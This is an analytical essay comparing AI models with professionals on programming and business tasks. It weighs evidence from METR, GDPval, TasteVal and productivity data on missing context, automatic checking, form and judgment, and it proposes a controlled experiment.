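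Companies often rely on estimates of time saved instead of trials. heise online's *OpenAI publishes a vague report on the state of AI in companies* gives OpenAI's estimate that people save 40 to 60 minutes on each day they use AI, and that some groups, such as data scientists, save 60 to 80 minutes. The lower range is about 8–13% of an eight-hour day. This is plausible, but the programmers in METR's first trial mistakenly believed that AI was saving them a fifth of their time.

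Even accurate estimates of time saved can overstate the benefit. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. Their median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question about value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may not matter much to the project, and nobody would have built it without AI.

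The survey probably overstates the gains in value too. METR got responses from only about 2% of the people it emailed, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. Seven people gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

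Speeding up one part of a job also leaves the other parts as slow as before. In a July note, METR (2026) uses a formula from economics to calculate how much more a researcher produces when AI speeds up only the coding:

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1 / (σ − 1))

U is the researcher's overall gain, β is the share of time spent coding before AI, and g is how much faster coding has become. σ describes how easily extra code can replace other work. If σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of that other work.

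If coding used to take 40% of a researcher's time and is now three times as fast, the overall gain depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. With σ at 2, the gain is 1.8-fold. With σ at 0.5, it is about 1.45-fold, and even instant coding would raise it to only about 2.8-fold. The same reasoning applies to an analyst who can build a spreadsheet three times as fast but still has to wait for the client's data.

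A Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of 100,000 programmers suggests that such limits matter in practice. According to DeepTech's *MIT追踪10万名开发者，揭示了AI编程的转化真相* (2026), AI increased the amount of code 17-fold but the amount of software by only about 30%. Some of the extra code may be needlessly long, and some may be waiting for a person to review it.

### What companies' use of AI shows

If tests like GDPval measure something useful, people should use models more when the models' scores improve. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2 December 2026) looked for this pattern among the company's business customers.

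Weekly requests to OpenAI's most advanced reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Requests to all models rose only 1.4-fold. OpenAI also compared 19 types of department, such as engineering and sales, and found that use of the advanced models tended to grow faster where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval, with a correlation of 0.34.

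The correlation of 0.34 is weak, since it means that improvements on GDPval account for about 12% (0.34 squared) of the variation in growth between departments. With 19 departments, the 95% confidence interval by the standard formula runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the data are consistent with no relation. OpenAI concludes that benchmarks may help forecast usage but don't capture everything that affects it.

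A stronger correlation still wouldn't show that the models do good work. People might send more requests because a model is better, because their employer told them to use it, or because its first answer was wrong and they had to ask again. A department might also hardly use a model that does excellent work, because the company's security rules keep it from accessing the necessary files.

The amount of text that models produce is also a poor measure of quality. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. In June 2026, the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output per month as in November 2025, but this doesn't show that legal staff were doing 13 times as much legal work.

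Johnston and colleagues also found that the share of individual users who had given Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year. This fits METR's finding that models' time horizons are growing. However, the share is based on the tasks users assign, whether or not Codex completes them, and the task lengths are estimates.

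### Why national productivity can't settle it

US output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This is weak evidence for or against an effect of language models on productivity, because output per hour also changes when companies buy better machines, when demand falls, or when employment shifts between industries.

AI's contribution could also be large for the people who use it but hard to see in overall productivity figures. Suppose AI saves a fifth of the time on tasks that make up 5% of all working hours. That frees 1% of working hours, which adds only about a third of a percentage point to annual productivity growth if the change happens over three years.

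In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI. They still expect AI to have large, lasting effects, although they find that most firms use it lightly or not at all.

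A benchmark measures how well a model does the tasks it is given, so slow adoption doesn't refute a high score, and faster productivity growth would confirm one only if it could be traced to the kind of work in the test. A more direct check would take the tasks a company's employees had planned for the next month, randomly assign half of them to a model with human review, and compare the total time and the quality of the results. Selection bias would be less of a problem if managers chose the tasks before anyone knew which ones the model would get.

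### Testing people and models together

Since most people at work use AI as a tool, some researchers argue that tests of AI should include the people who use it. Haupt and Brynjolfsson call for "centaur evaluations", in which humans and AI solve tasks together, in *Position* (2025). They suggest having many people do the same writing or coding task with different models and comparing the results. METR did something close to this in its November pilot.

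They argue that such tests would encourage developers to build models that help people instead of replacing them. The tests could also directly measure how helpful a model is and how well people understand its output. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues go further in a separate 2026 paper, also titled *Position*, and say that the current focus on beating humans is guiding AI development in the wrong direction.

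The model that scores highest on its own may not produce the best results when a person works with it. Suppose model A answers 90 of 100 questions correctly but gives no sign of which ten are wrong, and the person using it finds and corrects two of the errors. Together they get 92 right. Model B answers only 85 correctly but marks 12 of its 15 wrong answers as doubtful, and the person corrects those 12. Together they get 97 right. A test of the models alone would rank A above B, even though the person gets more answers right with B.

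Tests with people are slow and expensive. A developer that wants to compare 20 versions of a model in a week can't recruit a new group of professionals for each one. The results also depend on who takes part. Somebody who has used agents every day for a year may get much more out of a model than a beginner.

Some decisions depend on what a model can do without people. An employer who wants to stop reviewing a model's invoices needs to know how many errors it makes when nobody is checking, and a team's score leaves out the errors the reviewer caught. Judging whether AI could take over its own development also requires knowing what it can do alone. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) tested whether the model could fully automate AI research and concluded, with some uncertainty, that it probably couldn't. Impressive results from skilled researchers working with the model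 would not have shown whether it could.

Some risks, however, call for testing a person and a model together. If the worry is that a criminal will use a model to plan an attack, testing the model alone could understate the danger, because the criminal can correct the model's mistakes and do the steps it can't.

Kulveit and colleagues would keep testing models on their own, and they propose a study that also tests people working with them. Programmers would work on real problem reports with or without AI, and a model would attempt the same reports by itself. Some of the programmers using AI would work alongside the model, and others would hand over the task and check the result later. The difference between this last group's results and the model's own would show how much checking improves the work. If that difference disappeared for some type of task, an employer could consider dropping the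 review there, provided the remaining errors were rare and cheap to fix.

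## Why results differ between programming and business analysis

Models tend to do best on programming tasks and worst on open-ended business questions, with exceptions in both fields. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on Mercor's accounting tasks, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed its tests. The difference may therefore depend less on the profession than on features that are more common in one profession's tests.

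The results probably differ for four reasons. A computer can check whether a program works, but not whether a plan to enter a new market is wise. Business tasks often depend on facts that nobody put in the request. Graders judge a report or a set of slides partly by its form and by whether its priorities make sense. Finally, researchers choose the people in the comparison differently, so the human standard may be higher in some business studies. Programming and business tests usually differ in all four ways, so the most useful evidence comes from experiments that change only one.

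### Automatic checking

An automatic check can help a model during training, during the task and during grading. In training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires an easy and reliable way to tell success from failure. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, credits this method with the gains in coding and mathematics. The method is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

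The pace of progress fits this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that the same may not be true of work that is harder to check. Progress didn't accelerate on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems, although a program scores that test too. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't focused on such problems in training. If so, automatic scoring helps only when developers use it in training. But the WeirdML data covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a change of pace.

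Training can also improve models' performance on business work. An experimental version of GPT-5 scored higher on GDPval after OpenAI gave it extra training for that benchmark. To measure how much automatic checking matters, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model for the same length of time, one on tasks that a program can score and the other on tasks that need human judgment.

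TasteVal gives more direct evidence about checks during the task. For four of the eight tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made a second version without the scoring rule. Models could no longer see the rule, the data used for practice scoring or any practice scores. They knew only that a hidden score existed and had to work out for themselves what a good result would look like. Two models made six attempts at each task:

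| Compute multiplier (95% interval) | With the scoring rule | Without it | Share of the multiplier that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 (0.64–1.85) | 0.54 (0.23–1.34) | 49% (19–104%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 (0.06–0.28) | 0.057 (0.021–0.16) | 40% (13–110%) |

Neither drop is statistically significant, because both intervals in the last column include 100%. The two models' results also aren't independent evidence, because both models did the same four tasks. If the scoring rule happened to matter unusually much on those four, both models would appear more dependent on it than they are.

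No expert did the version without the rule, so the 0.54 compares a model that lacked the rule with an expert who had it. If experts also needed twice as much computing time without it, Opus 5.0 would be at about 1.1x, slightly ahead of them. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore treat the lower figures as a minimum for how models would compare with experts under equal conditions.

Both models made their own tests in almost every attempt because the rule was missing. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess at the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its scores on that part often predicted the real score poorly. A business analyst has the same problem when a manager asks for "a good forecast" without saying which errors would be expensive.

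The main advantage of automatic grading is consistency. GDPval's graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. If there were no ties and every disagreement came from independent mistakes, each grader would be wrong about 18% of the time. A model whose work was really better on 90% of tasks would then win only 76% of its comparisons. Inconsistent grading can make a model's lead in business work look smaller, but it can't turn a lead into a loss, so it doesn't explain the studies in which professionals clearly won.

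### What the request leaves out

The best evidence on missing context comes from an experiment with GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length. These left out where in the files to find particular data, how to approach the problem and exactly how to format the result. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse on the short versions, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

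Patwardhan and colleagues show the size of the drop only in a chart. They ran the experiment on an earlier version of the task set, so its win rates don't match their main results. But the model and the underlying jobs stayed the same, so it's fairly clear that the shorter requests caused the drop.

It's less clear which omission hurt the results. A model that isn't told the client wants a two-page PDF can lose on format even if its analysis is excellent. A study could separate the two effects by removing only the formatting instructions from some requests and only the location of the data from others.

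As in TasteVal, no professional worked from the short requests. The people who produced GDPval's human deliverables had written the original requests, so they knew everything the short versions left out. A colleague given only the short version might also have done worse, or might have asked the manager for the missing details, which GPT-5 couldn't do, and done just as well.

Sometimes the missing information is a question the client didn't know to ask. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests agents on 50 tax cases with incomplete instructions and conflicting records. In one, Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. US homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly replied that Anna would qualify on either date.

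The agent answered the question correctly but didn't mention that Anna stops qualifying around the end of August 2027. If the sale fell through and Anna took a year to find another buyer, the omission could cost her up to $37,500 at a 15% tax rate. The agent would still get full marks on a test that checked only the answer. An experienced tax adviser would probably have mentioned the deadline, but the example doesn't show how many would. Surge AI sells data for training models, so it has a reason to choose examples that show models need more training data.

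Programming depends on context too, but more of it is usually written down. A model can read the existing code, the tests and the record of past changes, while much of what an accountant knows about a company is unwritten. Where programmers rely on unwritten knowledge, models struggle too. METR identified such knowledge as one probable reason why AI slowed down experienced programmers in its trial. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, no model at the time scored above 30% on the messier half of METR's original software tasks.

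Stronger models still have this problem to some extent. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it still occasionally misread subtle instructions. This suggests that a model can be extremely good at the technical part of a job but less reliable at working out what it has been asked to do.

OpenAI has seen a similar difference internally. Newsroom America reports that its models do worse on the tasks employees give them than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. Naam adds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam describes the internal tasks as research tasks, so models can fall short of their test scores even on technical work.

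Impossible requests could explain part of the gap between the internal figures and METR's, but not why it is growing. If the slope of METR's curve stays the same, a constant share of impossible requests shortens a one-hour horizon and a ten-hour one by the same factor. Something else has to change for the gap to grow, and one possibility is that employees who trust a new model more may start giving it vaguer and harder jobs.

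### How much does form matter?

GDPval's graders explained each of their choices, and Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to sort the explanations by type of fault. The table combines their seven types into three:

| Faults per 100 samples | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Missing content, missing files or wrong format | 8.5 | 10.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |
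| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 9.0 |

Gemini and Grok did much worse because they left out things the client had asked for. A careful employee would rarely forget to attach a spreadsheet, and models don't need better business judgment to avoid this mistake. Factual errors were rare for every model, though graders may have missed some, because a wrong number in a spreadsheet is harder to notice than a missing chart and only shows up if somebody recalculates it.

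Claude's faults add up to about 15 per 100, but it lost about 52 of every 100 comparisons, so most of its losses had another cause, or one that the sorting missed. In many of them, the work was presumably complete, usable and free of obvious errors, but the expert thought the professional's was better. Automatic tests of programs don't measure this difference, because a clumsy solution that works gets the same mark as an elegant one. The maintainers' reviews suggest that models might look worse at programming if code were compared the way GDPval compares reports.

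Layout is probably a smaller part of the problem than it first appears. Claude did best of the four models on every file type except plain text. GPT-5 led on plain text, but its win rate there was apparently low. If models lost mainly because of ugly slides and broken tables, they should have done best on plain text. However, the plain-text tasks come from different occupations than the slide and spreadsheet tasks, so they may also be harder in other ways.

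Models do worse on longer tasks in both fields. Their win rates in GDPval were highest on tasks that take a professional up to two hours and fell steadily on longer ones, and their success rates in METR's programming tests also fall as tasks get longer. A study with two-hour programming tasks and 20-hour business projects would therefore make models look better at programming even if the subject made no difference.

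Comparing occupations should be the most direct way to find out whether the field of work affects the results, since GDPval includes software developers as well as accountants and financial staff. Patwardhan and colleagues plot win rates for each occupation, but in the text they say only that some were low for every model and others were close to parity for several. They also name three sectors in which the strongest models came close to professionals: government, retail and wholesale trade. These aren't technical sectors, so the results don't show a simple split between programming and business.

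Even exact figures for each occupation would be weak evidence, because the public set has only five tasks per occupation. Suppose a model's win rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points. Its average win rates for software developers and accountants would then have to differ by about 44 points before chance was an unlikely explanation. Using all 30 tasks per occupation would reduce that difference to about 16 points.

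### METR's tests of judgment

In November, METR's tests included tasks for which a program can't check success. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. METR rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier, models had been "clearly below the bar". The bar is evidently lower than being useful to METR, since Opus 5.5 reached it without producing a useful design.

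The improvement within a year shows that models can get better at this kind of work, even though it is hard to score. The task doesn't show how far models lag behind people. Researchers discard many of their own ideas, so it would help to know what share of designs from METR's staff their colleagues would find useful. Mixing some of these anonymously with the models' designs would also reduce the risk that graders reject a design because an AI wrote it.

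In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR probably used the dataset from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), since it had used that dataset in September to test Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). The dataset has 951 critiques of short texts about ethics, politics, AI safety and similar subjects. Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as correctness and strength, and give it an overall score.

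Nobody can look up whether utilitarianism is true, but people who disagree about it can often agree on whether a particular objection is good. Similarly, two executives might disagree about whether to open stores in Italy but agree that a memo's argument about labour costs makes no sense.

One of the texts is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains a moral claim. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only describes what someone believes. They gave between 0.95 and 1 to another critique, according to which the moral claim is hidden in the second premise.

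Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking much. Showing models worked examples made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes, so part of the weakness comes from poor elicitation.

Cooper and colleagues compare models by checking whether each one ranks critiques of the same text in the same order as an expert. The penalty for getting a pair in the wrong order is larger when the expert's scores are further apart. If the expert scores two critiques at 1 and 0, the penalty is 1. If the scores are 0.35 and 0.30, it is only 0.05. They average the penalties over all the pairs for each text, and then over all the texts, to get the model's final error. This is a sensible way to score judgment because it hardly penalises a model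 for disagreeing about near-ties, where experts would probably disagree too.

But most of the answer key comes from one person, Emery Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951 critiques. The next most active expert rated 211. Experts who disagreed strongly discussed the critique and could add a revised rating. If METR's human scores came from people in this group, those people had a large advantage over the models, as did the EuroExec specialists who wrote their own checklists. A fairer comparison would use philosophers who had read the instructions but never discussed the ratings with Cooper.

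The choice of critiques may also have favoured people. Cooper and colleagues had their best model judges rate many AI-written critiques, then added ones on which the judges disagreed. As with APEX-Agents, this kind of selection can make models look weaker next to people.

METR's results are therefore reasonable evidence that models still have trouble with judgment, but they don't reliably measure the size of the gap. Faisal notes that there were few such tasks, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve on them. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that tasks like these are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

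### Two kinds of business analysis

Some business analysis is very close to programming. If a manager asks for last month's sales in each region, an analyst can write a database query, run it and compare the total with the company's accounts. BIRD, a widely used test of writing database queries, runs the model's query and compares its result with a reference query's.

This kind of check is reliable only if the reference answers are correct. Suppose the question is how many active customers a company has, and the reference query counts people with two accounts twice. An analyst who counts each person once is right but gets no credit. If 10% of the reference answers were wrong, a perfect analyst would score about 90%. A model that scored 95% would probably have learned some of the test's mistakes, as models may have done with the emotion labels in HUME.

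The word "active" causes a different problem because it could mean customers who bought something this month, this year or ever. The test needs one answer, so its writer has to pick a definition. At work, the analyst would ask the manager which one to use. When a model writes a correct query for the wrong definition, the mistake looks like a programming error but comes from missing context.

Other business analysis begins before anyone knows which query to write. If sales fell in March, the manager may need to look at prices, late deliveries, a competitor or the loss of one large customer. No program can determine which of these is worth a week of an analyst's time. The company may not find out for months whether it investigated the right thing, and it usually never learns what the other analyses would have shown.

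In political science, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Both tasks are part of the same job and were measured against the same person, so a difference in human baselines can't easily explain why the models did well on only one.

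Scientists' published questions were a very high standard, though, because scientists drop their bad ideas and journals reject some of the rest. A model that can't beat the published questions might still choose better ones than a typical analyst does in an ordinary week.

METR saw a similar weakness when it gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task alongside the software tasks. The model chose poorly when deciding which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. An analyst who makes the same mistakes can calculate everything correctly and still give the manager the wrong advice.

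This division helps explain how models can get every accounting task right and still do badly on executives' questions. Mercor's accountants had to find and combine numbers that had one correct value, while the questions in EuroExec required a recommendation. It also explains why the label "business" is a poor guide to how well models will do. The best models met almost 90% of the criteria on BusinessCaseBench, whose business school questions sound open-ended but are specific and come with the relevant facts.

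### Who sets the human standard

The choice of people to compare with a model can affect the result as much as the choice of profession. Claude clearly beat the 12 accountants in Mercor's comparison, but it might have only tied with the experts who checked the answer key.

Programming results show a similar split. Models look strong compared with the contractors behind METR's time horizons, who are new to the code, but AI hindered the programmers in the 2025 trial, who knew their projects well. The two studies measure different things, but programmers who know their projects are clearly a harder standard.

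Studies also treat human failures differently. METR leaves them out of its human times, while Mercor includes even a score of 0% in its accountants' average. If Mercor had used METR's method and counted only accountants who got everything right, it might have had to exclude all of them.

These differences in the human standard alone could produce much of the conflict between published studies, but they can't explain results from experiments that kept the standard the same. GDPval used the same human deliverables when it shortened the requests, and TasteVal used the same expert scores when it removed the scoring rule.

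### The comparison nobody has made

Missing context has the strongest experimental support of the four explanations, and it affects models in programming as well as business. Automatic checking has probably helped training a great deal, but the evidence that models depend on it during a task comes from four tasks and could be due to chance. Form accounts for some losses, especially among weaker models. Judgment is probably a larger obstacle than form, but few tests measure it well. Differences in human baselines make all four effects harder to detect, because they can move a result in either direction.

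None of this shows that people cope better than models when context or a scoring rule is missing, because only the models had to work without them. To find out, researchers could take 20 programming tasks and 20 business tasks that take professionals about equally long, and prepare four versions of each:

| | Full request | Short request |
|---|---|---|
| **With a way to check the result** | Closest to most programming tests | Tests whether a check makes up for missing context |
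| **Without a way to check it** | Closest to GDPval | Closest to much of ordinary office work |

Models and professionals would do all four versions, with a different professional for each attempt at a task. Both could send questions to the person who wrote the request. Experts in each field would then compare the results without knowing who made them. They would judge the code as well as the reports, rather than leaving the code to tests.

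Missing context would be the better explanation if short requests hurt models' performance more than people's in both fields. If models did worse than people only in business analysis, even with a full request and a way to check the result, the cause would have to be something about the work itself, such as the judgment it requires.

With two professionals for each version and five hours per attempt, the human work would take 1,600 hours. At the $119 an hour that TasteVal paid, it would cost about $190,000 before grading. Human graders spent more than 1,600 hours judging a single model on GDPval.
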